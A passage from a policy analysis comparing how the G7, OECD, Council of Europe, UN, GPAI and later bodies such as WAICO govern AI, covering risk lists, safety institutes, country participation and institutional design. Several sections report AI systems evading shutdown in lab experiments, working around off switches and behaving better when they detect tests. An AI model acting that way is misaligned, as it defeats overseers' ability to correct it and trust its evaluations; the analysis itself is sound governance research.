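- risks to health and safety, including a system's capacity to control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
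- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

This list is far more specific than anything else the five bodies wrote that year. The entry on cyber capabilities even acknowledges that the same skills are useful for defence. The last entry is odd because the disasters people fear most, such as the release of an engineered virus, would affect far more than one city.

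The entry on self-copying models comes closest to describing loss of control. The code does not mention models that deceive their testers or try to avoid being shut down. Researchers had discussed both possibilities for years but had few examples in 2023.

The code's larger weakness is that it sets no threshold for any of these risks and does not require developers to stop training or postpone a release, whatever a test finds. If a model sometimes tried to copy itself to another server, its developer could decide that one attempt in a thousand was acceptable. The code also calls for "independent external testing" but does not specify who should do it, so the developer can choose the testers and decide how much of the model they see.

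In the G7's defence, there were no agreed standards for such tests in October 2023, and a threshold chosen in a hurry might have been meaningless. However, the governments could have asked each developer to decide and state in advance which results would make it stop. Sixteen companies promised to do roughly this at a follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024.

#### The Council of Europe's treaty

The treaty covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An attack that killed thousands of people would clearly do so, so a government could use the treaty's risk rules against a dangerous model. But the treaty does not mention such attacks. In the preamble to the final text, the negotiators were concerned about the misuse of AI for repression, through unlawful surveillance and censorship (Council of Europe (2024)).

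The clause on bans and moratoriums is poorly suited to these dangers because it leaves the decision to each government and covers only "certain uses" of AI. A government can ban facial recognition in schools, but a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous whatever its intended use.

The Council of Europe (2023) draft of 18 December would have made governments consider the "severity, duration and reversibility" of possible harm, although negotiators had not yet agreed on the article. The final text has "severity and probability" instead. Adding probability was reasonable, but without reversibility the text no longer distinguishes a catastrophe from a serious mistake.

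The exemptions for national security, defence and unreleased systems also exclude many of the advanced AI systems that could be most dangerous, such as an intelligence agency's hacking model. Article 25 slightly offsets this by requiring the parties to share information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that emerge in research.

#### The UN interim report and GPAI

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence took another approach in its interim report of December 2023, which sorts risks by source: technical limitations, inappropriate use, the way people and machines interact, and the vulnerability of those affected. The body also wrote of "known, unknown, and as yet unknowable harms". A fixed list would miss the unknowable ones, so it makes more sense to have somebody watching for new harms. Accordingly, one of the seven functions the body proposed was "horizon scanning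 for risks", and another included coordinating the response to an emergency.

The scanning became the UN Scientific Panel's job. The emergency function disappeared, and by September 2024 the experts were proposing what the United Nations called "light institutional mechanisms".

GPAI's ministers, who met the same month, offered only more applied projects.

### What did the Bletchley summit add?

The United Kingdom held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders welcomed their code. The summit was about "frontier AI", which means much the same as the G7's "advanced AI systems". Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration there. The group was much broader than the G7 and included China, the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria.

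According to the UK government, the countries agreed that serious risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control", and were particularly concerned about cyber-security, biotechnology and disinformation. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The OECD's Recommendation of 2019 and UNESCO's of 2021 preceded the text, although Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) described it as the first international declaration on AI. It was, however, the first time the United States and China had signed the same warning about catastrophe.

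| Text | Weapons and cyber-attacks | Loss of human control | Very large failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, end of 2023 | "Misuse" and digital security only | Not mentioned; override clause added in 2024 | "Unreasonable safety risk" |
| Hiroshima code | Both listed | Models that copy themselves or train others | Chain reactions, up to the scale of a city |
| Council of Europe draft, December 2023 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Severity and reversibility of harm, in a disputed article |
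| UN interim report | Dual use and cyber-security | The "autonomy" of AI systems as a challenge for regulation | Coordinated emergency response |
| Bletchley declaration | Cyber-security and biotechnology | "Issues of control" | "Catastrophic" harm |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* was better at identifying the dangers than at addressing them. In it, governments gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did no more than "encourage" companies to be open about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The declaration is no more binding than the Hiroshima code and much less detailed about what to test.

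#### The safety institutes

That week's practical results mattered more. The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, and other governments later set up their own. The institutes employ engineers who run models themselves and try to make them do dangerous things. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint results from pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models.

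None of the five bodies had the staff or the mandate to examine advanced AI models for dangers. The AI safety institutes had both, but they had no general right to examine a model, so they depended largely on developers to give them access.

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Thirty countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and 100 experts contributed. The review covers loss of control but makes no policy recommendations. Its chair, Bengio, says in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the governments asked the experts not to make any. He now co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, which works under a similar restriction.

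In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both governments were moving away from "safety" in the broad sense, towards national security and, in the American case, competitiveness. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the institutions needed for independent assessment of AI as still "embryonic". It wrote that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and suggested that more countries build their own safety institutes.

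### How do the 2023 texts look in 2026?

The Panel warned that the gap between fast-improving AI and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It expects advanced models to let novices do harm in areas such as cyber-security and biotechnology. It also found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and growing evidence that some already do. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

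Bengio went further when he presented the report, saying in a statement published by the United Nations that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. This was one Co-Chair's statement, and he was not predicting a catastrophe. Science can't guarantee the safety of a new drug or aircraft either, but regulators demand independent evidence before anyone may sell one. The Panel's report makes the same comparison and concludes that without such checks the safety of AI "largely depends on developer goodwill".

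The Hiroshima code's list of risks holds up well against these findings. By 2026 AI developers were reportedly using AI to write 75% of their new code, so the list's reference to "training other models" seems less far-fetched than it might have in 2023. The Panel reported that some forecasters expect this use of AI to create a feedback loop that speeds up progress and makes control harder.

The code's method has aged less well because it relies on tests. Leading models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and can behave better than they otherwise would. A developer might therefore follow the code carefully and still publish reassuring results that are wrong. One partial answer in the Panel's report is to examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. No text from 2023 requires developers to give outside evaluators the deeper access they would need to do this.

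Monitoring after release is similarly limited, because a company that has published its model's weights cannot see how people use their copies or stop them from removing the safeguards.

The OECD's override clause also looks less reliable than it did in 2024. A company can install an off switch, as the clause recommends, and still have a system that works around it. The shutdown experiments do not prove that this will happen in ordinary use, since researchers often design such situations to provoke bad behaviour. But good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use if the model detects that it is being tested.

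Leading developers have set the missing risk thresholds themselves and now restrict the release of models that exceed them. The Panel found no standard way of measuring these risk levels and no outside verification.

#### Slowing down by agreement

At the report's launch, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait". He argued that the further AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and people will have over it (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He was urging governments to act faster, not asking developers to slow down.

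An international agreement on the pace of frontier AI development would be much harder to reach than another declaration. Governments would have to agree on how to measure a model's capabilities, who may check the measurements and which results would require work to stop. The Hiroshima code left all three questions open. The agreement would also need both the United States and China, since developers in either country would be reluctant to pause while rivals in the other continued. Of the five bodies, only the UN has both as members, and its Scientific Panel is not allowed to recommend a pause.

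### Should the five bodies take this on?

Some people, including Guterres and Altman, want a single strong institution, while others would rather existing bodies adopt firmer rules. In June 2025 CAIDP repeated its call for a duty to terminate systems that evade human control, this time to the G7's data protection authorities. Such a duty would go well beyond the OECD's clause, which recommends only having the means to terminate them.

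The case for using the five bodies is that they already exist and have governments as members. The G7 includes the United States, where the leading American developers are based. The OECD runs a reporting system that could include questions about thresholds, and the Council of Europe has experience writing binding law. Voluntary institutes can't replace any of this, because only a government can compel a developer to let an institute test its model.

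In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues argue instead that it is premature to consolidate AI governance in one place, because the technology changes too quickly and nobody yet knows which approach will work. They prefer a loose network of institutions, like the internet, which can reroute traffic if one connection fails. Overlapping efforts would then serve as experiments. They also expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, because a group that includes both the United States and China will have less common ground.

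Their argument is persuasive for most of AI policy, where countries can try different rules and copy the ones that succeed. If one country's rules on hiring software fail, the damage stays mostly in that country, and others can learn from it. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because the harm can spread to other countries. For example, if a country allows the release of a model that helps people make a pathogen, good rules elsewhere will not keep the disease out.

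That is a reason for common minimum rules, but not necessarily for giving the work to these five bodies. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes specialists and secure computers, which the institutes have and the OECD's secretariat does not. Dividing the work would be more realistic. The G7 could set thresholds and a duty to stop in a revised code, national laws could give the institutes the right to test, and the UN could keep China in the discussion. The G7's part would be the quickest to start, since its leaders promised in 2023 to review and update the code as the technology changed.

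## Which countries had a say?

In 2023 the seven members of the G7 could influence almost every international text on AI, while most other countries had a say only at the UN. The five bodies have since offered newcomers several ways to take part, but most of these let a government support an existing text without much power to change it.

### Who belonged to what at the end of 2023?

| Body | Members | Japan | India | Brazil | Kenya | China |
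|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 countries; the EU also takes part | Member and chair | Summit guest | Summit guest | Absent | Absent |
| OECD | 38 countries | Member | Partner, not an adherent | Partner and adherent | Neither member nor adherent | Partner, not an adherent |
| Council of Europe | 46 countries | Negotiated the treaty as a non-member | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UN | 193 countries | Member | Member | Member | Member | Member |
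| GPAI | 28 countries and the EU | Member | Member | Member | Absent | Absent |

The G7 and the OECD seldom vote. They work by agreement, so a member's power comes mainly from being able to withhold its consent.

Japan had the most influence of these five countries. It chaired the G7 while officials wrote the Hiroshima code, sat on the OECD Council and chaired GPAI until India took over. Japan could negotiate the wording of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but had no vote when the members' ministers adopted it.

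India and Brazil could vote in GPAI and at the UN. Their leaders attended the Hiroshima summit as guests, so they could speak but had no part in approving the G7's communiqué. Both are "key partners" of the OECD and can join some of its meetings. Brazil had also accepted the OECD AI Principles, but only members sit on the OECD Council, which changed the definition of an AI system in November 2023.

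Kenya and China could vote only at the UN, but China had more influence. It has a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council, and its companies build some of the world's leading models, so other governments had to consider its views even at meetings it did not attend. Kenya had neither advantage, and its two-year term on the Security Council had ended in December 2022, seven months before the Council's first meeting on AI.

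Sources disagree about the size of GPAI because some count the EU as a country. Outlook Business' *Global Partnership on AI member nations unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration* quotes an Indian minister who spoke of "29 partner countries" in December 2023. The list on GPAI's website has 29 names, but one is the European Union.

### How many countries were left out?

The best-known figures come from the 2024 final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which examined seven initiatives outside the UN:

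- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's treaty (2022–2024)
- GPAI's ministerial declaration (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- a ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit (2024).

A country counted as a party if its own government had endorsed the relevant document. Belonging to the EU or the African Union was not enough, so an EU endorsement did not count as an endorsement by each of the 27 EU countries.

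| Initiatives a country was party to | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| All seven | 7 |
| Six | 2 |
| Five | 5 |
| Four | 7 |
| Three | 10 |
| Two | 23 |
| One | 21 |
| None | 118 |

The 118 countries that were party to none of the initiatives include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. They include only one of the 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western European and Others group, which includes Canada and Australia.

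No country outside the G7 could have been party to all seven, because the sample includes a statement by the G7's own ministers. The number at the top of the table is therefore less informative than it looks. The European figures also depend heavily on the choice to count negotiating the treaty as involvement, since every Council of Europe member took part. San Marino, with about 34,000 people, probably counts as involved for that reason alone.

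The figure of 118 is more robust, because removing any initiative from the sample could not lower it. These countries may still have had some contact with AI governance, since the Advisory Body deliberately excluded UNESCO's Recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024.

The count also treats a government that signed a finished document the same as one that spent months drafting it, so it probably makes influence look more evenly distributed than it was. Kenya and China, for example, were absent from most of the five bodies, but neither is among the 118 countries because both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

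ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credited India and the African Union with an active part in shaping the results of the 2025 Paris summit, but found that over 100 countries still had "no meaningful voice".

### What could the other countries join?

The Advisory Body acknowledged that the OECD Principles, the Hiroshima AI Process and the Council of Europe's treaty were open to more supporters, but doubted that this would make them representative and legitimate quickly enough. Whether they become so depends largely on what new supporters are allowed to change.

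#### The Hiroshima Friends Group

Japan launched the Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process. Kenya joined on 14 May, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A May 2025 membership list in the ministry's *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* includes India but not Brazil or China. Kenya and Nigeria were the only African members then, and Egypt joined later that year.

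By March 2026 the group had 66 countries and regions, but only 34 attended its second meeting in Tokyo that month, nine of them represented by ministers. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that Brazil sent an observer.

At the meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced an action plan of voluntary workshops, courses and studies. Some could be useful. The World Bank and Japan planned courses on AI skills and infrastructure, while Thailand offered to host a workshop where Southeast Asian officials would test an OECD policy toolkit and comment on it. Singapore planned to compare Southeast Asia's own AI guide with the Hiroshima code. Other entries mostly describe what companies were already doing, such as Anthropic's publication of safety evaluations.

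The plan gives members no role in revising the code, which the G7 had finished before the group existed. Joining is therefore mainly a way to show support, and members get some training and useful contacts in return.

#### GPAI

When GPAI (2024) announced its merger with the OECD, it promised to seek more diverse members, particularly low- and middle-income countries. Members influence GPAI's work by approving its programme, endorsing its policy reports and deciding whom to admit.

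To join, a country must pay €20,000 a year, adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it actively promotes responsible AI, and be able to nominate qualified experts, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. It may attend meetings while members consider its application.

For a country such as Kenya, the fee might be a smaller obstacle than finding experts its ministries can spare. Such a country would also have to accept principles that it had no part in writing and that only the OECD Council can amend. The only new members since the merger, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are both high-income countries.

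#### The treaty

India, Brazil, Kenya and China did not help negotiate the Framework Convention, so they could join only by invitation once it is in force. They would have to accept the existing text but would gain a seat at the Conference of the Parties. The text is general enough that the conference's recommendations on how to interpret it matter a good deal, so joining early would give these countries more influence than joining the Friends Group.

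#### The UN

Any country can take part in the UN Global Dialogue without an invitation. Kenya could speak in Geneva on the same terms as Japan. It can also join the consultations on "common understandings" due before the next session in 2027, and so try to change a text before it is adopted.

The drawback is that the text will not bind governments or companies. Small delegations may also struggle to use their equal rights because following a long negotiation takes staff and technical knowledge.

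### What did BRICS and China offer instead?

#### BRICS

At a summit in Johannesburg in August 2023, President Xi Jinping announced that the BRICS countries would start an AI study group to exchange information and work towards widely accepted standards. Brazil, India and China belonged to BRICS, but Japan and Kenya did not.

The study group has not become a rule-making body. In a statement on AI governance issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders said they wanted the UN to play the central role.

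#### From China's initiative to a new organisation

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi presented in October 2023, was a set of principles with no members or staff. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) identifies two of these principles as important for what came later. One is that countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and the other is that they should develop AI as a global public good under the UN.

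On 26 July 2025 China proposed an organisation to put such ideas into practice. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, describes the proposal as a response to demands from the Global South, meaning mainly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" when he presented it, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

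Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries joined within weeks. The members include China, Brazil and Kenya, but not Japan or India.

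WAICO has not yet started full operations. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first of the 38 founding members at the time to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Any state can join WAICO. Under the agreement, a Council will take decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. SESEC lists three priorities: training and technology for developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. WAICO's programme looks more like GPAI's than the G7's, because none of these priorities is a code for developers or a test for dangerous models.

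#### Would joining WAICO bring more influence?

Brazil and Kenya have a better formal position in WAICO than in the Hiroshima AI Process because they are founding members. However, WAICO still has to settle much of its leadership and governance, and Canada and France had the most practical influence in the early GPAI even though members had equal votes. China will host WAICO's headquarters and has far more AI expertise than most other members. SESEC considers it an open question whether the result will be real pluralism or the spread of Chinese standards.

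China is also offering AI training, which many developing countries want. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions 5,000 places on specialised AI courses. That is small compared with the need, since the UN's Advisory Body estimated that a fund for AI skills, computing power and data would require $350 million to $1 billion a year. But governments never created that fund, and a ministry with no staff who can evaluate an AI system may value a training place more than a seat on a drafting committee.

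Many governments have avoided choosing between the two sides. Kenya, Indonesia and Laos belong to both WAICO and the Hiroshima Friends Group, and Brazil and Senegal belong to both WAICO and GPAI. Ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave keynote speeches at the Friends Group's meeting in Tokyo in March 2026, and four months later both countries were among WAICO's founding members in Shanghai.

### Is it better to be quick or to include everyone?

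One argument for small groups of like-minded states is that they can act faster. The G7 wrote its code in about five months. The UN promised a scientific panel in September 2024 and took almost seventeen months to appoint its members. Chatham House argues that competition between the United States and China has stalled global talks on AI governance, and that neither country would currently accept enforceable rules. Waiting for all countries to agree could therefore mean having no guidance while the technology advances.

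Even the Advisory Body, which wanted a universal system, found selectivity "understandable at an early stage", when governments are still experimenting and competing over norms.

The G7 acted quickly partly because it has few members and partly because its code was voluntary. The same seven governments have not published a more precise version in the three years since, and GPAI's 29 members could not agree on a new hosting arrangement in time. Small groups can act quickly when their members want much the same thing, but the G7's members disagreed about regulating AI companies.

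One argument for including everyone is fairness. The UN warned in a press release, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people" who had no say in the decisions. Exclusion also affects which subjects governments discuss. The Advisory Body found that major initiatives paid relatively little attention to subjects that matter to particular regions, such as access to computing power and discrimination against marginalised groups. Kenya, for example, might have raised these subjects in Hiroshima but had no delegation there.

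Including more countries also has a practical purpose, because if seven countries ban a dangerous use of AI, a company can offer it from an eighth. The Advisory Body thinks that red lines can be enforced only with worldwide support and monitoring.

That is convincing for AI that is cheap to build and use, but less so for the most advanced models. The Advisory Body itself pointed out that any given system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced systems get more expensive. Very few countries can build a leading model today, so an agreement between the United States and China would do more for the safety of those models than the signatures of a hundred other countries. But as costs fall, developers in many more countries will be able to build models with the same dangerous abilities, and rules that those countries never accepted will be of little use.

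Governments could also combine the two approaches by having a small group write a draft and giving others a chance to change it before it is final. If the G7 revises the Hiroshima code, it could ask the Friends Group's members for written comments and publish its reasons for rejecting any comment. This might add a few months, but it would give Kenya and India influence over the text that they lacked in 2023. Brazil and China would gain no influence unless they joined the group or the G7 consulted them separately.

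## Did the bodies cooperate or compete?

The five bodies cooperated most on definitions, principles and analysis, much of which the OECD supplied, and they competed over who should lead. This competition has sharpened since 2023 because the United States now rejects global AI governance, while China wants the UN at its centre.

### How did the OECD's wording spread?

#### The G20 and GPAI

On 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its AI Principles, G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, attached G20 AI Principles to their statement. The annex has the same five principles as the OECD text and shares phrases such as "capacity for human determination". In a footnote, the G20 (2019) acknowledged that the annex "draws from the OECD principles and recommendations".

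However, the ministers wrote that the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without endorsing them. China, India and Russia could therefore agree that AI should be fair and safe without accepting the OECD's advice on their own policies. The ministers also said that the principles were non-binding.

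The G20 annex that China supported in 2019 was copied from the OECD Principles and has not been updated with them. It has no definition of an AI system and lacks the clause on overriding misbehaving systems that the OECD added in 2024. It is therefore weaker on advanced AI than the current OECD Principles.

GPAI's link to the OECD tightened over time. The *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* endorsed values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI", but new members must now adhere to the Recommendation itself.

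#### The treaty and the AI Act

The Framework Convention and the EU's AI Act, both written to be legally binding, also adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, as revised in November 2023, almost word for word. The Act's definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, part of an online guide to the Act.

| Part of the definition | OECD | Framework Convention | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
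| Goals | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Same | Same |
| Method | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same | Same |
| Outputs | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Same | Same |
| Effect | Outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Outputs "may influence" them | Same as the OECD |
| Autonomy | A second sentence notes that systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Same | The system "is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
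| Change after release | The second sentence notes that adaptiveness varies too | Same | The system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The difference between "can" and "may" is unlikely to matter, but the EU's treatment of autonomy could. The OECD observes that AI systems differ in autonomy, whereas the Act makes autonomy part of the test for what counts as an AI system. Recital 12, in the Act's introduction, describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement. A company could argue that its software has no autonomy and so falls outside the Act, though the OECD text gives that argument less support.

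The Council of Europe says in its explanatory report that the treaty's definition of AI is "drawn from" the OECD's. The negotiators thought highly of the OECD experts' work, and they wanted different instruments to use the same terms so that governments could apply them consistently. Officials in a country that has to follow both the treaty and the OECD Recommendation, for example, can decide once whether a welfare scoring tool counts as AI. The negotiators included the OECD's new wording in their draft of 18 December, less than six weeks after the OECD adopted it.

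The AI Act's recital calls for a definition of AI "closely aligned with the work of international organisations" but doesn't name the OECD. Both the recital and the treaty's explanatory report distinguish AI from software that follows "rules defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission negotiated the treaty for the EU while lawmakers were finishing the Act, so its officials may have carried the phrase from one text to the other.

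Shared wording is better evidence of cooperation than a list of documents that negotiators consulted. According to the explanatory report on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, its negotiators took account of the OECD and UNESCO Recommendations, the Hiroshima texts and the AI Act, and drew inspiration from the Bletchley Declaration. They could have read all of these without using any, and the treaty contains nothing like the Hiroshima code's list of dangers.

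A common definition determines only which software a rule covers, not what the rule requires. A chatbot meets all three definitions, but of the three texts only the AI Act currently puts enforceable duties on its developer.

### What did the OECD do for the G7?

The OECD acted as the G7's analyst when it wrote the 2023 report on generative AI, and as its secretariat when it took on the reporting framework for the Hiroshima code. This suited the G7 because it has no staff of its own and its seven members already pay for the OECD as members. The arrangement also gave the OECD a role in overseeing the most advanced AI, for which its own principles had no separate rules.

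Although the OECD can keep such a scheme running, it can't make the G7 leaders stay interested. It launched the second version of the framework about three weeks before the Evian summit, but Brookings pointed out that the leaders' texts from the summit did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process.

### Where did the bodies get in one another's way?

By the end of 2021, the OECD and UNESCO each had general AI principles, and the OECD and GPAI each had an expert network. More recently, the UN Scientific Panel has covered much of the same research as the International AI Safety Report.

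Roberts and colleagues see little need for UN negotiators on autonomous weapons to coordinate with engineers who write risk management standards for businesses. They are more concerned about general principles, where they think separate efforts have needlessly fragmented the field.

Overlap also allows "forum shopping", where a government or company chooses the body most likely to give it the result it wants. At least four international organisations write technical standards for AI: ISO, the IEC, the IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union. If a customer asks for software that follows "a recognised international standard", the developer can pick the least demanding one.

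Governments also favour the bodies that suit them. The United States wanted GPAI to be hosted by the OECD, which China doesn't belong to. China argued for a central role for the UN, where it has a Security Council veto and where many developing countries share its complaints about access to technology.

Roberts and colleagues report that states with no part in drafting the Council of Europe's earlier conventions refused to ratify them, because they doubted the process was legitimate, and pressed for negotiations at the UN instead. They cite a study of the Council's cybercrime convention. India and Brazil, which did not help to negotiate the Council's AI treaty, could object to it on the same grounds. The UN has not yet produced a rival AI treaty.

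### What is a regime complex?

Political scientists call this arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of partly overlapping international institutions on one subject with no hierarchy among them. If UNESCO and the OECD gave a government conflicting advice about AI in schools, no higher body would decide which was right, and the government could follow either or neither.

Roberts and colleagues call the regime complex for AI "weak". Some bodies use one another's work, as the G7 did with the OECD's, but most of them work separately. In a strong regime complex, they would align their targets, share information and have a way to resolve conflicts.

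They trace the weakness to two causes. One is rivalry between states, which have no authority above them to enforce promises. The other is that the institutions often overlap and now have more members and harder problems than when they started. These causes need different remedies, since merging two secretariats reduces duplication but doesn't build trust between the United States and China.

### Should one body take charge?

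#### The OECD as the centre

By 2021, there was already good reason to think this fragmented system was centring on the OECD. The G20 had taken up the OECD's AI principles, GPAI had its secretariat there, and governments generally preferred to assign AI governance to existing organisations. On this view, an organisation can lead without legal power because others trust its expertise and adopt its terms. The spread of the OECD's 2023 definition of AI fits this view well.

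But the OECD has much less influence over behaviour than over vocabulary. Neither it nor the G20, which has borrowed its text, can order a company to delay a dangerous model. Roberts and colleagues want the OECD to do more, but they worry that some states will ignore its work because most of its members are European.

#### The gains and risks of centralising

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared one central institution with many separate ones in *Fragmentation and the future* (2020), a paper that Roberts and colleagues cite repeatedly. Fragmentation lets countries and companies follow different standards. It also disadvantages small civil society organisations, which can't afford to send people to meetings at the OECD, the UN and the Council of Europe in the same month. A single institution would help with both problems.

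The main risk is that a central institution's mandate is often hard to adapt, which is a serious problem when the technology changes so fast. If a 2019 treaty had created a world AI agency using that year's OECD definition of AI, its members might all have had to renegotiate the treaty before the agency could deal with chatbots. The OECD Council, by contrast, approved new wording for the definition about three weeks after its committee did. Looser systems adapt more easily and give companies and researchers more ways to take part.

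This comparison is more useful for designing an institution than for deciding whether to try to create one. It treats centralisation as an option open to governments, but the governments that matter most may never agree to it, however good the design.

#### Strengthening what exists

Roberts and colleagues would rather improve the existing regime complex than replace it. When negotiations stall in one forum, work can continue in another, and small agreements may build trust over time. They cite climate policy as a precedent. After the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, governments relied less on a single global bargain and encouraged cities and companies to act as well, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) supplied the evidence.

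One proposal is for an expert body to develop common goals for AI. Its proponents would prefer one at the UN but doubt that this is feasible, so they suggest the OECD as a stopgap on economic and social questions. The OECD could publish rankings and indicators that let governments compare themselves with others. To make this more acceptable to countries outside the OECD, the G20 could commission the work, as it did with parts of international tax policy.

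Kerry and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of the internet, which has no central governing body. Loosely connected organisations set its technical rules, and ICANN, a nonprofit corporation, manages domain names. They admit that this history is also a warning, because the same networks spread harmful information and engineers had to add security later. Wyckoff, one of the four authors, is a former OECD official, so he is not a neutral judge of whether the existing bodies work.

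The comparison with climate policy fails for the most dangerous AI. A city that cuts its emissions helps the atmosphere a little whatever other cities do, but a single developer that releases a dangerous model can undo the caution of all the others. Roberts and colleagues accept that states compete more over AI than over climate policy. They also observe that so few places can develop and regulate advanced AI that an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks. Better coordination among dozens of bodies would not by itself produce that agreement.

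#### A climate panel for AI

In 2023 many people wanted a new body. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviewed 49 proposals and sorted them into seven models, from scientific panels to agencies that would distribute AI's benefits.

Several proposals were modelled on the IPCC. Kemp and others had suggested a panel that would assess the state of AI every three years and publish quicker reports on urgent issues. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman wanted an independent scientific body to advise governments on questions as basic as what AI is. Another group proposed a Global AI Observatory, which would keep a database of incidents and a register of the most important systems.

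Roberts and colleagues object that the IPCC grew out of decades of international scientific cooperation, which AI lacks. This has been less of an obstacle than it seemed, since the UN Scientific Panel published a report within five months of starting work. Maas and Villalobos's review contains a more serious objection, that companies own much of the evidence about AI and need not share it with the UN Panel, whereas climate scientists can measure sea temperature without asking permission.

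#### A nuclear agency for AI

Other proposals took the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Altman and two other founders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted an international authority for the most powerful AI. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment, none of which the five bodies can do.

Under a proposal by Trager and others, a new organisation would certify whether each country's regulators met an agreed standard, rather than send international inspectors into companies. Members would put up trade barriers against countries that failed. For example, if a country refused to test its developers' models, other members could block imports of its AI and of products that contained it. Companies would reveal their secrets only to their own government, which might make the system easier to accept.

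Roberts and colleagues make several objections to an IAEA for AI:

- AI doesn't depend on a scarce physical material in the way that nuclear weapons do.
- The agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work.
- Large technology companies would have strong commercial reasons to try to influence it.
- Governments don't agree about AI's dangers as they did about nuclear weapons, and even the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

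The objection about materials is the least convincing. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and China. An agency could start by monitoring those sites, at least while dangerous abilities remain expensive to build. The political objection is much harder to answer, because both governments would have to let outsiders restrict an industry that each sees as vital to competing with the other.

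### How do these ideas look in 2026?

#### The GPAI merger

The 2024 merger fits the view that AI governance centres on the OECD. It also matches what Roberts and colleagues recommended, since two existing bodies combined their work instead of creating a third. When it announced the merger, the OECD (2024) promised to pool the two organisations' expert networks.

The merger is weak evidence of a wider trend because GPAI needed a new hosting agreement and had few alternatives. It reduced duplication among countries that already worked together but did not address the rivalry between the United States and China.

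#### The United States

American policy has changed with each administration, but the United States has usually preferred to work with allies. The first Trump administration joined GPAI partly to counter China, while the Biden administration also worked through the UN General Assembly and the Council of Europe. Kerry and colleagues note that the United States and China even supported each other's AI resolutions at the General Assembly.

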